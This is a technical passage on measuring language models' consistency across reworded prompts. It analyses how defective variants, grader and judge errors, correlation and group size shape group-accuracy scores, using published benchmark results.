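| Defective variants (v) | Groups affected, k = 4 | Groups affected, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
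| 3% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% |

Here k counts only the variants that might be defective. If the original wording is sound, a group of four has k = 3.

If v is 3% and k is 10, a perfect model that loses credit on every defective variant has a per-prompt accuracy of 97% but a group accuracy of only about 74%. Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that the model was sensitive to wording, although the benchmark's defects caused the entire gap. Weaker models lose less group accuracy because they would have failed some of the affected groups anyway, so defects also make strong and weak models look more alike.

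The independence assumption often fails. An ambiguous or complicated original is likely to produce several bad paraphrases, and defects that cluster this way affect fewer groups. The 1,320 rephrasings flagged in VQA-Rephrasings could have affected anywhere from 440 to 1,320 groups. The formula, with k = 3, gives about 1,305. Without the second round of checking, these rephrasings would have made up 0.8% of all prompts but affected up to 3.3% of groups. The true loss of score can also be smaller than the table indicates, because a model may still give the expected answer to a defective variant.

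Small checks give only a rough estimate of v. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, annotators reviewed 20 paraphrases in each language, and the weather example was the only failure in English. With one failure in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. To show that v is below 1%, a researcher would need to check about 300 randomly chosen variants and find no defects.

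### How selection changes the score

Even if every variant is valid, the score depends on which ones the researchers keep. If they try many rewordings on a model and keep only those it fails, that model's group accuracy will be zero, however rarely it fails on ordinary rewordings. Other models with similar weaknesses will also score low. Comparing the model used for selection with one that wasn't would unfairly favor the second.

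*Hallucination-R1* builds this kind of selection into the writer by training a paraphrasing model with a reward for valid paraphrases that made a question-answering model fail. The trained writer was then tested against Llama 3.1 8B, using TruthfulQA questions that Llama had answered correctly in their original wording. With one paraphrase per question, the untrained writer produced a paraphrase that passed the meaning check and made Llama fail on 34% of the questions, and the trained writer did so on 55%. The increase is partly because more of the trained writer's paraphrases passed the meaning check (87%, up from 65%). Dividing by those pass rates gives the failure rate among valid paraphrases, which rose less, from roughly 53% to 63%, and this rise reflects harder wording.

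Keeping only the rewordings that a model fails also raises the share that are defective. Suppose that 3% of candidates are defective, and that a model fails 80% of the defective ones but only 10% of the sound ones. About 20% of the failures will then be defective. *SPARTA* (2025) searched for rewordings that would defeat models that mark the part of an image a text describes. A manual review of 310 pairs of prompts found that the main weakness of its automatic checker was accepting too many false paraphrases. Some prompts from a rival method were so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

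Keeping only mild rewordings has the opposite effect. *Hallucination-R1* tested Qwen3-8B on factual questions from the SimpleQuestions benchmark, reworded by four writers, including Qwen3-8B itself. The model answered every valid rewording correctly for 10.8% of the questions when it had written the rewordings, but for only 5.7% to 6.3% when one of the other three writers had. Per-prompt accuracy fell less, from 24.5% to between 21% and 22%. A likely reason is that Qwen3-8B tends to write near-copies, but it may also have produced phrasings that it answers more accurately. The number of valid rewordings per question may also have differed between writers.

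Strict checking can unintentionally make a test easier. A checking model that misreads an unusual but valid rewording will reject it, and the model under test might well have misread it too. Faghih and colleagues therefore call the instability they measured a conservative lower bound. This holds only if few defective variants passed the check, because defects raise the measured instability.

A group accuracy score refers to a particular set of variants. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know who or what wrote the variants, which ones the researchers removed, and whether any tested model's answers influenced which ones they kept.

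## How grading errors can look like sensitivity to wording

A model can fail a group even when every rewording is valid and all its answers are correct, because the program, model or person grading them sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a rewording leads the model to state the same correct answer in a different form. If the grader recognises only one of the two forms, the model looks sensitive to wording, although only the presentation of its answer has changed.

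### From the response to the mark

A grading program can make mistakes when it looks for the final answer in a response, which may run to several paragraphs, or when it decides whether that answer matches the reference.

*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two rules for finding the answer in responses to GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. The strict rule looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, and the flexible rule takes the last number in the response. If the right answer is 45, a response ending "The answer is 45" passes under both rules, but one ending "They pay £45 in total for the 3 tickets" fails under both, because the strict rule finds nothing and the flexible rule finds 3. In the paper's own comparison, two set-ups that differed under the strict rule were almost level under the flexible one, with 816 and 818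 right answers out of 1,119.

A grading program can also extract the right answer but fail to match it to the reference answer. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), models in the Gemma 3 family usually followed the required format on tasks that involved extracting information from a text, but pattern-matching rules still greatly understated their accuracy, often because the answers were too wordy. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that the scores of models that reason before answering depend strongly on the rule used to extract the answer. It proposes adding a step where the model restates its final answer.

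A model may give no answer, either because it refuses or because it reaches the length limit while still reasoning. Both normally count as wrong, but neither shows that the model would have answered incorrectly. If one wording prompts longer reasoning than another, the two may be graded differently only because of the length limit. Faghih and colleagues give "not attempted" its own grade on factual questions, which shows how much of a model's inconsistency involves refusals. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B received different grades for different wordings of 47% of the questions. Its accuracy was only about 1%, so most of those changes must have been between wrong answers and non-attempts. Such changes don't affect group accuracy, even though they make the model look unstable.

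Maiti and Chowdhury's news-sorting experiment separates the format of an answer from its content. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B labelled a story about golf's Ryder Cup "Sports" under both the original instruction and a paraphrase, but after the paraphrase it left out the brackets around a list, so the output was no longer valid JSON. Across 4,000 news excerpts, the model chose the same category under both instructions 94% of the time, but it produced valid JSON much less often after the paraphrase. Chance explains little of this drop, because repeating the original instruction three times gave the same JSON result every time for 98% of the excerpts.

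Whether to mark such a reply wrong depends on the purpose of the test. A firm testing a program that needs JSON should mark it wrong because the program can't use it, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model understood the story should mark it right.

### How much sensitivity disappears with a better grader

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies came from the grading. They tested four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates, which varied how the instruction was worded, how the options were labelled and how the response was requested. The three multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set of templates, and each of the three open-ended benchmarks had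 its own.

The researchers then compared two ways of grading. For multiple-choice questions, the older method checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, rather than reading a written reply, and the researchers could apply it only to the four open models. For NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, it counts the words that the response shares with the reference answer. For MATH, it extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference. The other method uses a language model as a judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the original question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

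The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the older method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

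The models' rankings also varied less between templates. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation over all pairs of templates, using the same models for both methods.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rule-based or probability scoring | Judge |
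|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | not available | 0.81 |

The correlation for NarrativeQA is 0.40 in the paper's text and 0.59 in its table, but it rises either way. With all seven models, the judge's correlations on the three multiple-choice benchmarks reach 0.90 to 0.95. Part of that increase probably comes from adding three stronger models, which would rank above the others under almost any template.

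The MATH result shows that a rule-based grader can be as steady as a judge if it recognises equivalent answers. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because switching to the judge also meant switching from option probabilities to written replies. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much it would matter to grade the same reply more strictly or leniently.

A bigger limitation for group accuracy is that standard deviations and rankings depend only on each template's total score, in which gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each with one model's responses to all 12 templates. All 12 responses received the same mark on 73% of the questions, which the researchers take as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. On the other 27%, human markers still judged the model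 right with some templates and wrong with others. That share was 12% on SimpleQA, 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Under the all-correct rule, the model gets no credit for these questions.

Faghih and colleagues also found that results varied with wording after they removed some of the usual grading problems. They counted equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer and turned off random sampling of responses. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of GSM8K questions correctly in their original wording, but its results still differed between wordings for 15% of the questions. Better grading therefore removes much of the variation in average scores, but a model still gets many tasks right in only some wordings.

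### Rewordings that change the form of the answer

In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) studied prompts that ask for a bare label or a single choice. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and gave them to five compact models, with random sampling turned off. Many variants led the models to reply in conversational prose, which an exact-match grader marks wrong.

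Liu and Meng also searched for the right label as a whole word anywhere in the response, which is a more lenient way to grade. They found it in only about 22% of the responses to variants of these prompts, so formatting was not the only problem. They say that the other 78% drifted away from the permitted answers entirely. But that would mean no response chose a wrong label from the list, so the 78% probably includes some ordinary wrong answers.

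Even this search can misjudge a reply. It would miss one that calls a film review "favourable" when the label is "positive", and it would accept "this is not a positive review". The result shows that rewording changed the form of the replies and that searching them for the label doesn't restore the lost accuracy, but it can't show how often the models misjudged the question. A rewording that drops the request for a bare label also changes the task, which makes prose a reasonable reply.

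*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* shows a grading error more clearly, because the researchers graded the same responses twice. One of their five prompts for ARC-Challenge asks the model to think step by step and give the letter of the answer on the last line. Their grading program accepted a response only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter. Responses usually began with words such as "Let" or "First" and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence, so the program rejected most of them. With this prompt, all five main models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

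The researchers tried two fixes. In one, they searched the responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is". In the other, they added a line asking for the final answer and made the model complete it with one of the four letters.

| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Step-by-step prompt, original rule | Phrase search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
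| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Average | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

Some of Qwen2.5's responses repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, which interfered with the phrase search. Forcing the model to answer with a letter solves that problem, but the model may then get credit for an answer it hadn't reached by itself.

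With the original rule, average group accuracy over the five prompts could have been at most 14.2%, because group accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on the worst prompt. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the models were extremely sensitive to wording.

The audit shows that the grader caused this collapse, but it doesn't show that wording caused the other differences, because its prompts differ in more than wording. One has no explicit instruction. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by 47 points on AG News, the news-sorting benchmark, but the same kind of change had little effect on the two reasoning benchmarks. The researchers suggest that separating the instruction from the text may make it unclear whether the model should classify a single sentence or continue it, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the large drop came from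 the prompt's layout.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

When a second language model grades the answers instead of rules, the marks depend on that model and its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how much rewording those instructions changes a judge's scores. It covers 33 combinations of dataset and type of judgement, such as whether an answer is correct, how good a dialogue or summary is, and whether an answer follows from the evidence. Five models judged each combination under five wordings, giving 825 conditions.

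The main measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It is 1 if all the wordings lead to the same score and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The judges were fairly consistent when one wording was repeated five times, with a kappa of 0.89. Across different wordings, the average kappa in the study's results table was 0.40, although the drop is given in the text as "0.89→0.24". Ten people who scored examples under the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80.

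Marking an answer against a reference is the part of the study closest to benchmark grading. Kappa averaged 0.47 on this task and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. The judges used a five-point scale, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between right and wrong.

Rewording the judge's instructions could also change which model ranked first. One judge scored four models on 100 examples per task. For correctness on SQuAD v2, a question-answering benchmark, 43% of rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one dialogue test, no positions changed. SQuAD correctness was one of only two cases in which judges' agreement across wordings was above 0.61, the study's threshold for acceptable agreement. The rankings there may therefore have changed because the four models were so close that a few changed scores could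 reorder them.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. Each of 25 judges assessed 880 items twice under each of two differently worded instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether it is "accurate". The researchers measured how much lower agreement was between the two instructions than between repeats of the same one. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for ratings of how well a summary holds together, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for similarities between judges from the same company, only the first two reductions clearly exceeded the study's threshold of two points. A much smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026)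 is consistent with these results. One judge preferred the same response under both wordings for eight of ten questions, and another did so for seven.

Grading against a reference answer is easier than the judging in *JudgeSense*, so these losses may overstate the problem for ordinary grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge changed no model's average accuracy by more than 0.8 points, though this average too can hide changes to individual marks.

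If the same judge grades every response in a group with the same instruction, changes in the instruction's wording can't explain differences within the group. The judge may still react to differences in the questions or the responses. Researchers can remove the first of these by showing the judge the original question every time, whichever paraphrase the model received. This works only for paraphrases, because a variant that changes what is asked may need its own question and reference answer.

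### What a 1% error rate does to a group

Grading errors add up across a group in the same way as defective variants. If a grader wrongly rejects a share e of correct responses, and these errors are independent, a group of n correct responses fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Correct responses wrongly rejected | Groups of 4 that fail | Groups of 16 that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
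| 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 27.6% |

If a grader marks 1% of correct responses wrong, a perfect model would have a per-prompt accuracy of 99%. If the errors are independent, its group accuracy would be about 96% with four responses per group and 85% with sixteen. If they aren't independent, the share of groups lost could be as low as 1%, when all the errors fall on the same tasks, or as high as 4% with four responses and 16% with sixteen, when no group has more than one error. Kelly and colleagues, whose main score uses sixteen responses per group, audited their grader and examined refusals.

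Graders also accept some wrong responses, and the two kinds of error can cancel in an average. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 tasks correctly in all four wordings and the other 200 in none. The grader rejects 1% of the 3,200 correct responses and accepts 4% of the 800 wrong ones, so it makes 32 errors of each kind. Per-prompt accuracy stays at 80%, but group accuracy falls to about 77%, because one wrongly rejected response fails a whole task, while a task the model got wrong passes only if the grader accepts all four wrong responses. About 62 tasks now appear to depend on wording, although the model isn't sensitive to it.

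Errors by human graders add up in the same way. With 12 responses per question, a 1% error rate could give mixed grades to about 11% of the questions that a model answered correctly every time. Some of the 27% in Hua and colleagues' sample may therefore be due to grading errors, though they settled disagreements between graders by majority vote.

### Checks on the grader

The simplest check is to give the grader answers already known to be correct. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) did this with the reference answers from GSM8K and a 500-problem subset of MATH, writing each in six forms with changes such as extra spaces or a final full stop. The grader accepted all of them. The paper concludes that any remaining failures come from the model, but every test answer was inside the box that the grader searches first, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles answers given in prose. In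 a study of wording, the test answers should include the forms that each variant produces.

Researchers should use the same grader, judge instruction and length limit for every variant. They should count refusals, cut-off responses and unreadable answers separately for each variant, so that a sudden rise under one wording is visible. They should also keep the full responses so they can apply a second grading rule and see whether the gap between variants remains.

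Hand review is most useful for groups that failed by one response. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct responses. Among the groups it fails even though every response is correct, about 98% of four-response groups and 93% of sixteen-response groups will have lost only one mark. In *GEMS* (2026), researchers inspected every GSM8K response that their program had marked wrong. They restored the mark if the program had missed a clearly stated correct answer, but not if the response was cut off or the calculation was wrong. Reviewers may also find defective variants, such as those *FormInv* (2026) identifies in 4 of 129 groups of maths problems.

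If reviewers check only failures, their corrections can only raise the score. They should therefore also check a random sample of the groups that passed, preferably without knowing which wording produced each response.

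## How group size, chance and correlation set the score

Even when every variant is valid and the grader makes no mistakes, group accuracy depends on group size and on how the model's errors are spread across tasks.

### The range that accuracy allows

Suppose a model has a per-prompt accuracy of p on N tasks, each with k variants. Its group accuracy can't be higher than p, because it can't exceed the model's accuracy on any one variant.

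The lowest possible value comes from counting errors. The model gets Nk(1 − p) prompts wrong, and each wrong answer can fail at most one task. The share of failed tasks is therefore at most k(1 − p), so

max(0, 1 − k(1 − p)) ≤ group accuracy ≤ p

With p = 80% and k = 4, this range is 20% to 80%. Models A and B from the first section are at its two ends.

The independence baseline lies between the two ends. It is the group accuracy to expect if failures on different variants of a task were unrelated. If the variants are equally hard, a model with per-prompt accuracy p gets all k right with probability p^k. If difficulty varies, the baseline is the product of the accuracies on each variant, which is never more than p^k. The table shows the possibilities for a model with 95% per-prompt accuracy.

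| Variants per group (k) | Lowest possible | Independence (p^k) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 8 | 60% | 66.3% | 95% |
| 16 | 20% | 44.0% | 95% |

With four variants, the expected score under independence, p^k, is 1.5 points above the minimum and 13.5 points below the maximum. A highly accurate model can therefore score well above p^k but not much below it.

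### Why scores usually exceed p^k

The formula p^k assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. In practice, some tasks are easy for a model in almost any wording, and others are hard in most. Let θ be the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen wording of a given task correctly. The model passes a group of k wordings with probability θ^k, so the expected group accuracy is the average of θ^k over all tasks.

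Suppose θ is 100% for half the tasks and 80% for the other half, so per-prompt accuracy is 90%. With four variants, the model passes all of the first half and 41% of the second half, for a group accuracy of 70.5%. The formula p^k gives 65.6%. Differences in θ between tasks always raise group accuracy above p^k, because the average of θ^k is never less than the kth power of the average θ (Jensen's inequality).

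To calculate how large the effect is, we need to assume something about how θ varies. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use it to simulate benchmarks whose questions come in related clusters. Counting right answers under this assumption gives the beta-binomial model, which has two parameters. One is p, and the other is ρ, the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same task. If ρ is 0, every task has the same success rate. If ρ is 1, the model gets each task right in every wording or in none. Then

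group accuracy = ∏ [p(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [1 − ρ + jρ], multiplied over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

Each factor is the probability that the next answer is right when the previous j answers were right. For p = 90% and ρ = 0.2, the factors are 90%, 92%, 93.3% and 94.3%. They rise because each right answer makes it more likely that the task is easy. Their product is 72.9%.

| Variants per group (k) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
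|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 72.9% | 80.6% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 49.4% | 70.7% |

Every model in this table has 90% per-prompt accuracy. With sixteen variants, correlation alone raises group accuracy from 18.5% to 70.7%.

Researchers can estimate ρ from pairs of variants, because the model gets both right with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), which is the consensus score CS(2). But ρ doesn't fully determine the score for larger groups, because different distributions of θ can have the same ρ. With p = 90% and ρ = 0.2, the score could be anywhere from 70.1% to 73.9% for four variants, and from 26% to 64% for sixteen. The score is lowest when the model always fails about 2% of the tasks and has a 92% success rate on the rest. It is highest when the model never fails 64% of the tasks and has a 72% success rate on the rest. The beta-binomial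 model therefore gives a reasonable estimate for groups of four but a poor one for groups of sixteen.

### BRAINTEASER: three puzzles per group

BRAINTEASER's results show how much these baselines matter. Jiang and colleagues collected over ten thousand lateral-thinking puzzles from public websites and filtered them down to 373. Of these, 209 depend on the meaning of a sentence and 164 on the letters of a word. They turned each puzzle into a multiple-choice question with four options, the last of which is "None of the above".

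In one puzzle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday, which is possible because his horse is named Wednesday. The paraphrase uses "come into town" and "ride away" and keeps the same answer options. The third version, an altered variant, is about a pilot who takes off on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands on Tuesday, in an airplane named Tuesday. A rephrasing tool drafted the paraphrases and GPT-4 drafted the altered variants, and people then corrected both. In a sample of 102 items, reviewers judged that all the paraphrases and 97% of the altered variants required the same reasoning as the original.

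The table gives the results on sentence puzzles. The product of the three accuracies is the independence baseline.

| | Original | Paraphrase | Altered | Product | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.5% | 24.9% | 22.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| FlanT5 (11B) | 33.5% | 31.6% | 36.8% | 3.9% | 11.0% |
| RoBERTa-L | 43.5% | 40.2% | 46.4% | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT | 60.8% | 59.3% | 67.9% | 24.5% | 39.7% |
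| People | 90.7% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 77.8% | 88.9% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that group scoring barely lowers the human result but lowers every model's result a lot. ChatGPT's group score is 23 points below its average accuracy, while people's is only 3 points below. Much of that contrast comes from the difference in accuracy. At 92% average accuracy, people could not have scored below about 76%, whereas ChatGPT could have scored zero. ChatGPT did well against the independence baseline, scoring 15 points above the product of its accuracies. People scored 11 points above theirs, but they could have scored at most 13 points above it. Word puzzles show the same pattern. ChatGPT scored 29.3% against a product of 15.2%, and people scored 89.6% against 77.0%.

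People still score as more consistent, because their 88.9% is close to the highest score their accuracies allow (90.7%), while ChatGPT's 39.7% is far below its maximum of 59.3%. The human sample is small, though. Three people answered 102 questions, and the percentages fit 18 sentence puzzles in three versions each.

ChatGPT's failures on the original and the paraphrase mostly coincided. It got both right for 50.7% of the puzzles, whereas it would have done so for 36.1% if the failures had been unrelated. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61. Its results on the altered variant were less correlated with those on the other two versions. ChatGPT solved the altered variant for 78% of the puzzles it got right in both other versions and for 57% of the rest.

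The percentages also show why groups failed. Of the 209 sentence puzzles, ChatGPT got 126 wrong in at least one version. In 23 of those, it answered both wordings of the original puzzle correctly and got only the altered variant wrong, so those failures are not evidence against its robustness to paraphrase. It may have memorised the original answer, as Jiang and colleagues suspect happened with some puzzles, or found the new puzzle harder.

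In 2024 the benchmark became part of SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 9*, report best group accuracies of 95.0% on sentence puzzles and 96.9% on word puzzles. These scores aren't comparable with ChatGPT's 39.7%, because the organisers had released about 80% of the puzzles for training and expected the same kinds of trick to recur in the test. The sentence test also had only 40 groups. The winning entry passed 38 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 99%, and beat the next entry by one group.

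### Is the score high for the model's accuracy?

Johnson and Marasović propose "relative consistency" to separate group accuracy from per-prompt accuracy. A model's correct answers could be distributed over the prompts in many ways without changing their total number. Relative consistency is the share of all these possible arrangements in which group accuracy is no higher than the model's actual group accuracy.

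Model B from the first section has 4 wrong answers among 20 prompts. Those errors could be arranged in 4,845 ways, and in 1,280 of them they fall on four different tasks, as B's do. No arrangement gives a lower group accuracy, so B's relative consistency is 1,280/4,845, or 26%. Model A's is 100%, because no arrangement of its errors gives a higher group accuracy.

For n groups of two prompts and a right answers in total, the number of arrangements with exactly c complete groups is

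C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

out of C(2n, a). The first term chooses the complete groups, the second chooses the groups with one right answer, and the third chooses which of their two prompts is right.

A model can improve on both accuracy and group accuracy while its relative consistency falls. In an example by Johnson and Marasović with 100 pairs, one model has 65% accuracy and gets 45 pairs fully right, for a relative consistency of 93%. Another has 75% accuracy and gets 55 pairs fully right, but its relative consistency is only 37%. This is because the first model's 45% is above the 42% (0.65²) expected if its answers within a pair were independent, while the second's 55% is below the expected 56% (0.75²). The second model is the better one to use, but relative consistency is useful for someone choosing between training methods who wants to know which one makes a model more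 consistent than its accuracy alone would.

Relative consistency can also distinguish models that have nearly the same group accuracy. Johnson and Marasović recalculated published results for pairs of slightly different inputs. A grammar parser got 17.3% of its pairs fully right and a reading-comprehension model got 17.6%. The parser's per-prompt accuracy was 55.3%, so it would have got about 31% of its pairs fully right if its answers within each pair were independent. Its relative consistency was close to zero. The reading model's per-prompt accuracy was only 40.1%, but its relative consistency was 97.8%.

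The reading model's relative consistency was 97.8%, although its group accuracy was only 1.5 points above the independence baseline of 16.1%. With 974 pairs, an excess that small is still unlikely to arise by chance. Like a significance test, relative consistency measures how surprising an excess is, not how large, so a high value doesn't mean a model is very consistent. The difference between group accuracy and the baseline, or an estimate of ρ, measures the size.

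Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their calculation treats all prompts as equally difficult. Since differences in difficulty between tasks raise group accuracy, an ordinary model on an ordinary benchmark should score above 50% on this measure without any special robustness. A low value is therefore more informative than a high one. They generally advise against using the measure for groups of more than two, because one closely linked pair can raise the result for the whole group. ChatGPT's results on BRAINTEASER are this kind of case, because the original and the paraphrase were much more closely linked to each other than to the altered variant.

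The type of variant has a large effect on the correlation. Johnson and Marasović tested a model on CondaQA, a benchmark about negation, where its accuracy was 66% to 67% on each kind of pair. The model got both the original and a paraphrase right 58.2% of the time, well above the baseline of 44.0%. When the edit changed what the sentence negated, it got both right 42.9% of the time, slightly below the baseline of 44.7%. The correlation for the paraphrase pairs works out to about 0.63, close to ChatGPT's 0.61 on BRAINTEASER.

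### What guessing earns

A model that guesses independently among c options gets all k variants right with probability 1/c^k. For BRAINTEASER, with four options and three variants, this is 1/64, or 1.6%, and the simulated guessers scored 1.4% on sentence puzzles. But a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the same option for every paraphrase. If all the paraphrases have the same correct option, it passes a quarter of the groups by luck instead of 1/64.

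Designers can prevent this by making the correct answers within a group differ. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this in VisFactor, a benchmark that adapts 20 psychological tests of visual ability for models that take images as well as text. For example, VisFactor replaces the question of whether figure A matches figure B with four statements: A matches B, A differs from B, B matches A, and B differs from A. Random answers are right on all four 6.25% of the time, and a model that always answers yes never passes. On three such tests, Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave the same answer to each statement and its opposite, so it scored zero, whereas marking the statements separately would have given it 50%. Over the whole benchmark, changes like this lowered the score for guessing from 22.5% to 2.9%.

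Some of VisFactor's groups are large, so the scoring could seem unfair to models that get most questions right. In one test, the model sees a card and must judge whether each of eight other figures is the same card rotated. GPT-5.5 judged 88.1% of the 160 figures correctly but got all eight right for only half of the 20 cards. Most models didn't get all eight right for any card.

Huang and colleagues reply that the models with the best group scores also have the best scores on single judgments. The weak models' group scores of zero are expected, since their single judgments are about as accurate as coin flips. GPT-5.5 gets 88.12% of single judgments right, so if its failures were unrelated, its group score would be 0.8812⁸, or 36.4%. Its actual group score is 50%, which they take as a sign that the eight judgments test one ability.

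With only twenty cards, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from about 30% to 70%, which includes its baseline of 36.4%. A sharper test holds its accuracy fixed, as relative consistency does. If its 19 errors had fallen at random among the 160 judgments, at least ten cards would have had no errors only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5.5 is a favourable example. Qwen3.5-Plus also scored well above its baseline (30% against 17%), while Gemini 3.0 Flash scored slightly below its own (10% against 12%). A model could also score above its baseline simply because some cards are harder than others, whether or not the judgments test a single ability.

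The human results are a better reply to the objection. Huang and colleagues marked university students' answers by the same rule, and the students passed 83.3% of the card groups, so a high score is possible under the rule.

### Does all-correct scoring understate ability?

The most direct argument that it does concerns tests that pair images with captions. *Winoground* (2022) has 400 items, each with two images and two captions. In *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), models rate the fit of each image-caption pair separately. An item counts as correct only if both matching pairs get higher ratings than both mismatched pairs.

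Random ratings pass one item in six, because the two true pairings must have the two highest of the four ratings and there are six equally likely choices for the top two. This is higher than the 1/16 obtained by multiplying the chance of choosing both captions correctly (1/4) by the chance of choosing both images correctly (1/4), because the comparisons share the same four ratings and their results are therefore correlated.

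Several well-known models score below one in six. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that these scores are low because the rule imposes unnecessary conditions. They instead give credit if the two true pairings have a higher total rating than the two false ones. This raises the score of SigLIP-B16, a model that matches images with text, from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the estimated human score of 85.5%. They add that a model fine-tuned on the pairings it chose would get the same score under the original rule.

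But the new rule also makes the task easier. It relies on each caption belonging to a different image, so guessing now succeeds half the time. SigLIP's 67% is only 17 points better than guessing.

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how much of the lost accuracy comes from the scoring rule. The wrong image can get the higher rating for a caption because it gets higher ratings with both captions. In the five models they tested, this accounted for 60% to 64% of the failures to match captions to images, and in those cases the correct pairings still had the higher total rating. They then removed the part of each image's rating that the two captions share, which leaves the same caption rated higher for each image. Group accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32, an older model of the same type as SigLIP, rose from 9% to 31%.

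They prove that no correction can raise the score further without changing which caption ranks higher for each image. In the remaining 69% of items, the wrong caption ranks higher for at least one image. The original rule therefore understated ability, but perhaps not by much, since two coin flips would choose both captions correctly 25% of the time.

This problem arises because the rule compares ratings between different images. It doesn't affect tests in which a model answers each wording separately and a grader compares each answer with a reference.

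### Group sizes and small differences

Because scores fall as groups grow, comparing group accuracies with different k can hide a difference between two models. If failures are unrelated, a model with 95% per-prompt accuracy scores 66.3% on groups of eight, almost the same as a 90% model on groups of four. Comparing CS(k) at the same k avoids this.

Group scoring also widens small differences between accurate models. If failures are unrelated, models with 95% and 97% per-prompt accuracy score 81.5% and 88.5% on groups of four, so a 2-point gap becomes 7 points. With sixteen variants, it becomes 17 points. Near 100%, each point of per-prompt accuracy is worth about k points of group accuracy, where k is the number of variants. Correlation reduces the effect, and at ρ = 0.5 the gap with four variants is only 4 points. For weak models, the gap shrinks. With four variants and unrelated failures,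 accuracies of 30% and 40% become group scores of 0.8% and 2.6%.

The wider gap in group accuracy isn't stronger evidence that one model is better. Suppose researchers test the 95% and 97% models on 200 groups of four prompts, and all failures are unrelated. The 2-point gap in per-prompt accuracy and the 7-point gap in group accuracy are both about two standard errors, because the standard error grows by about the same factor as the gap.

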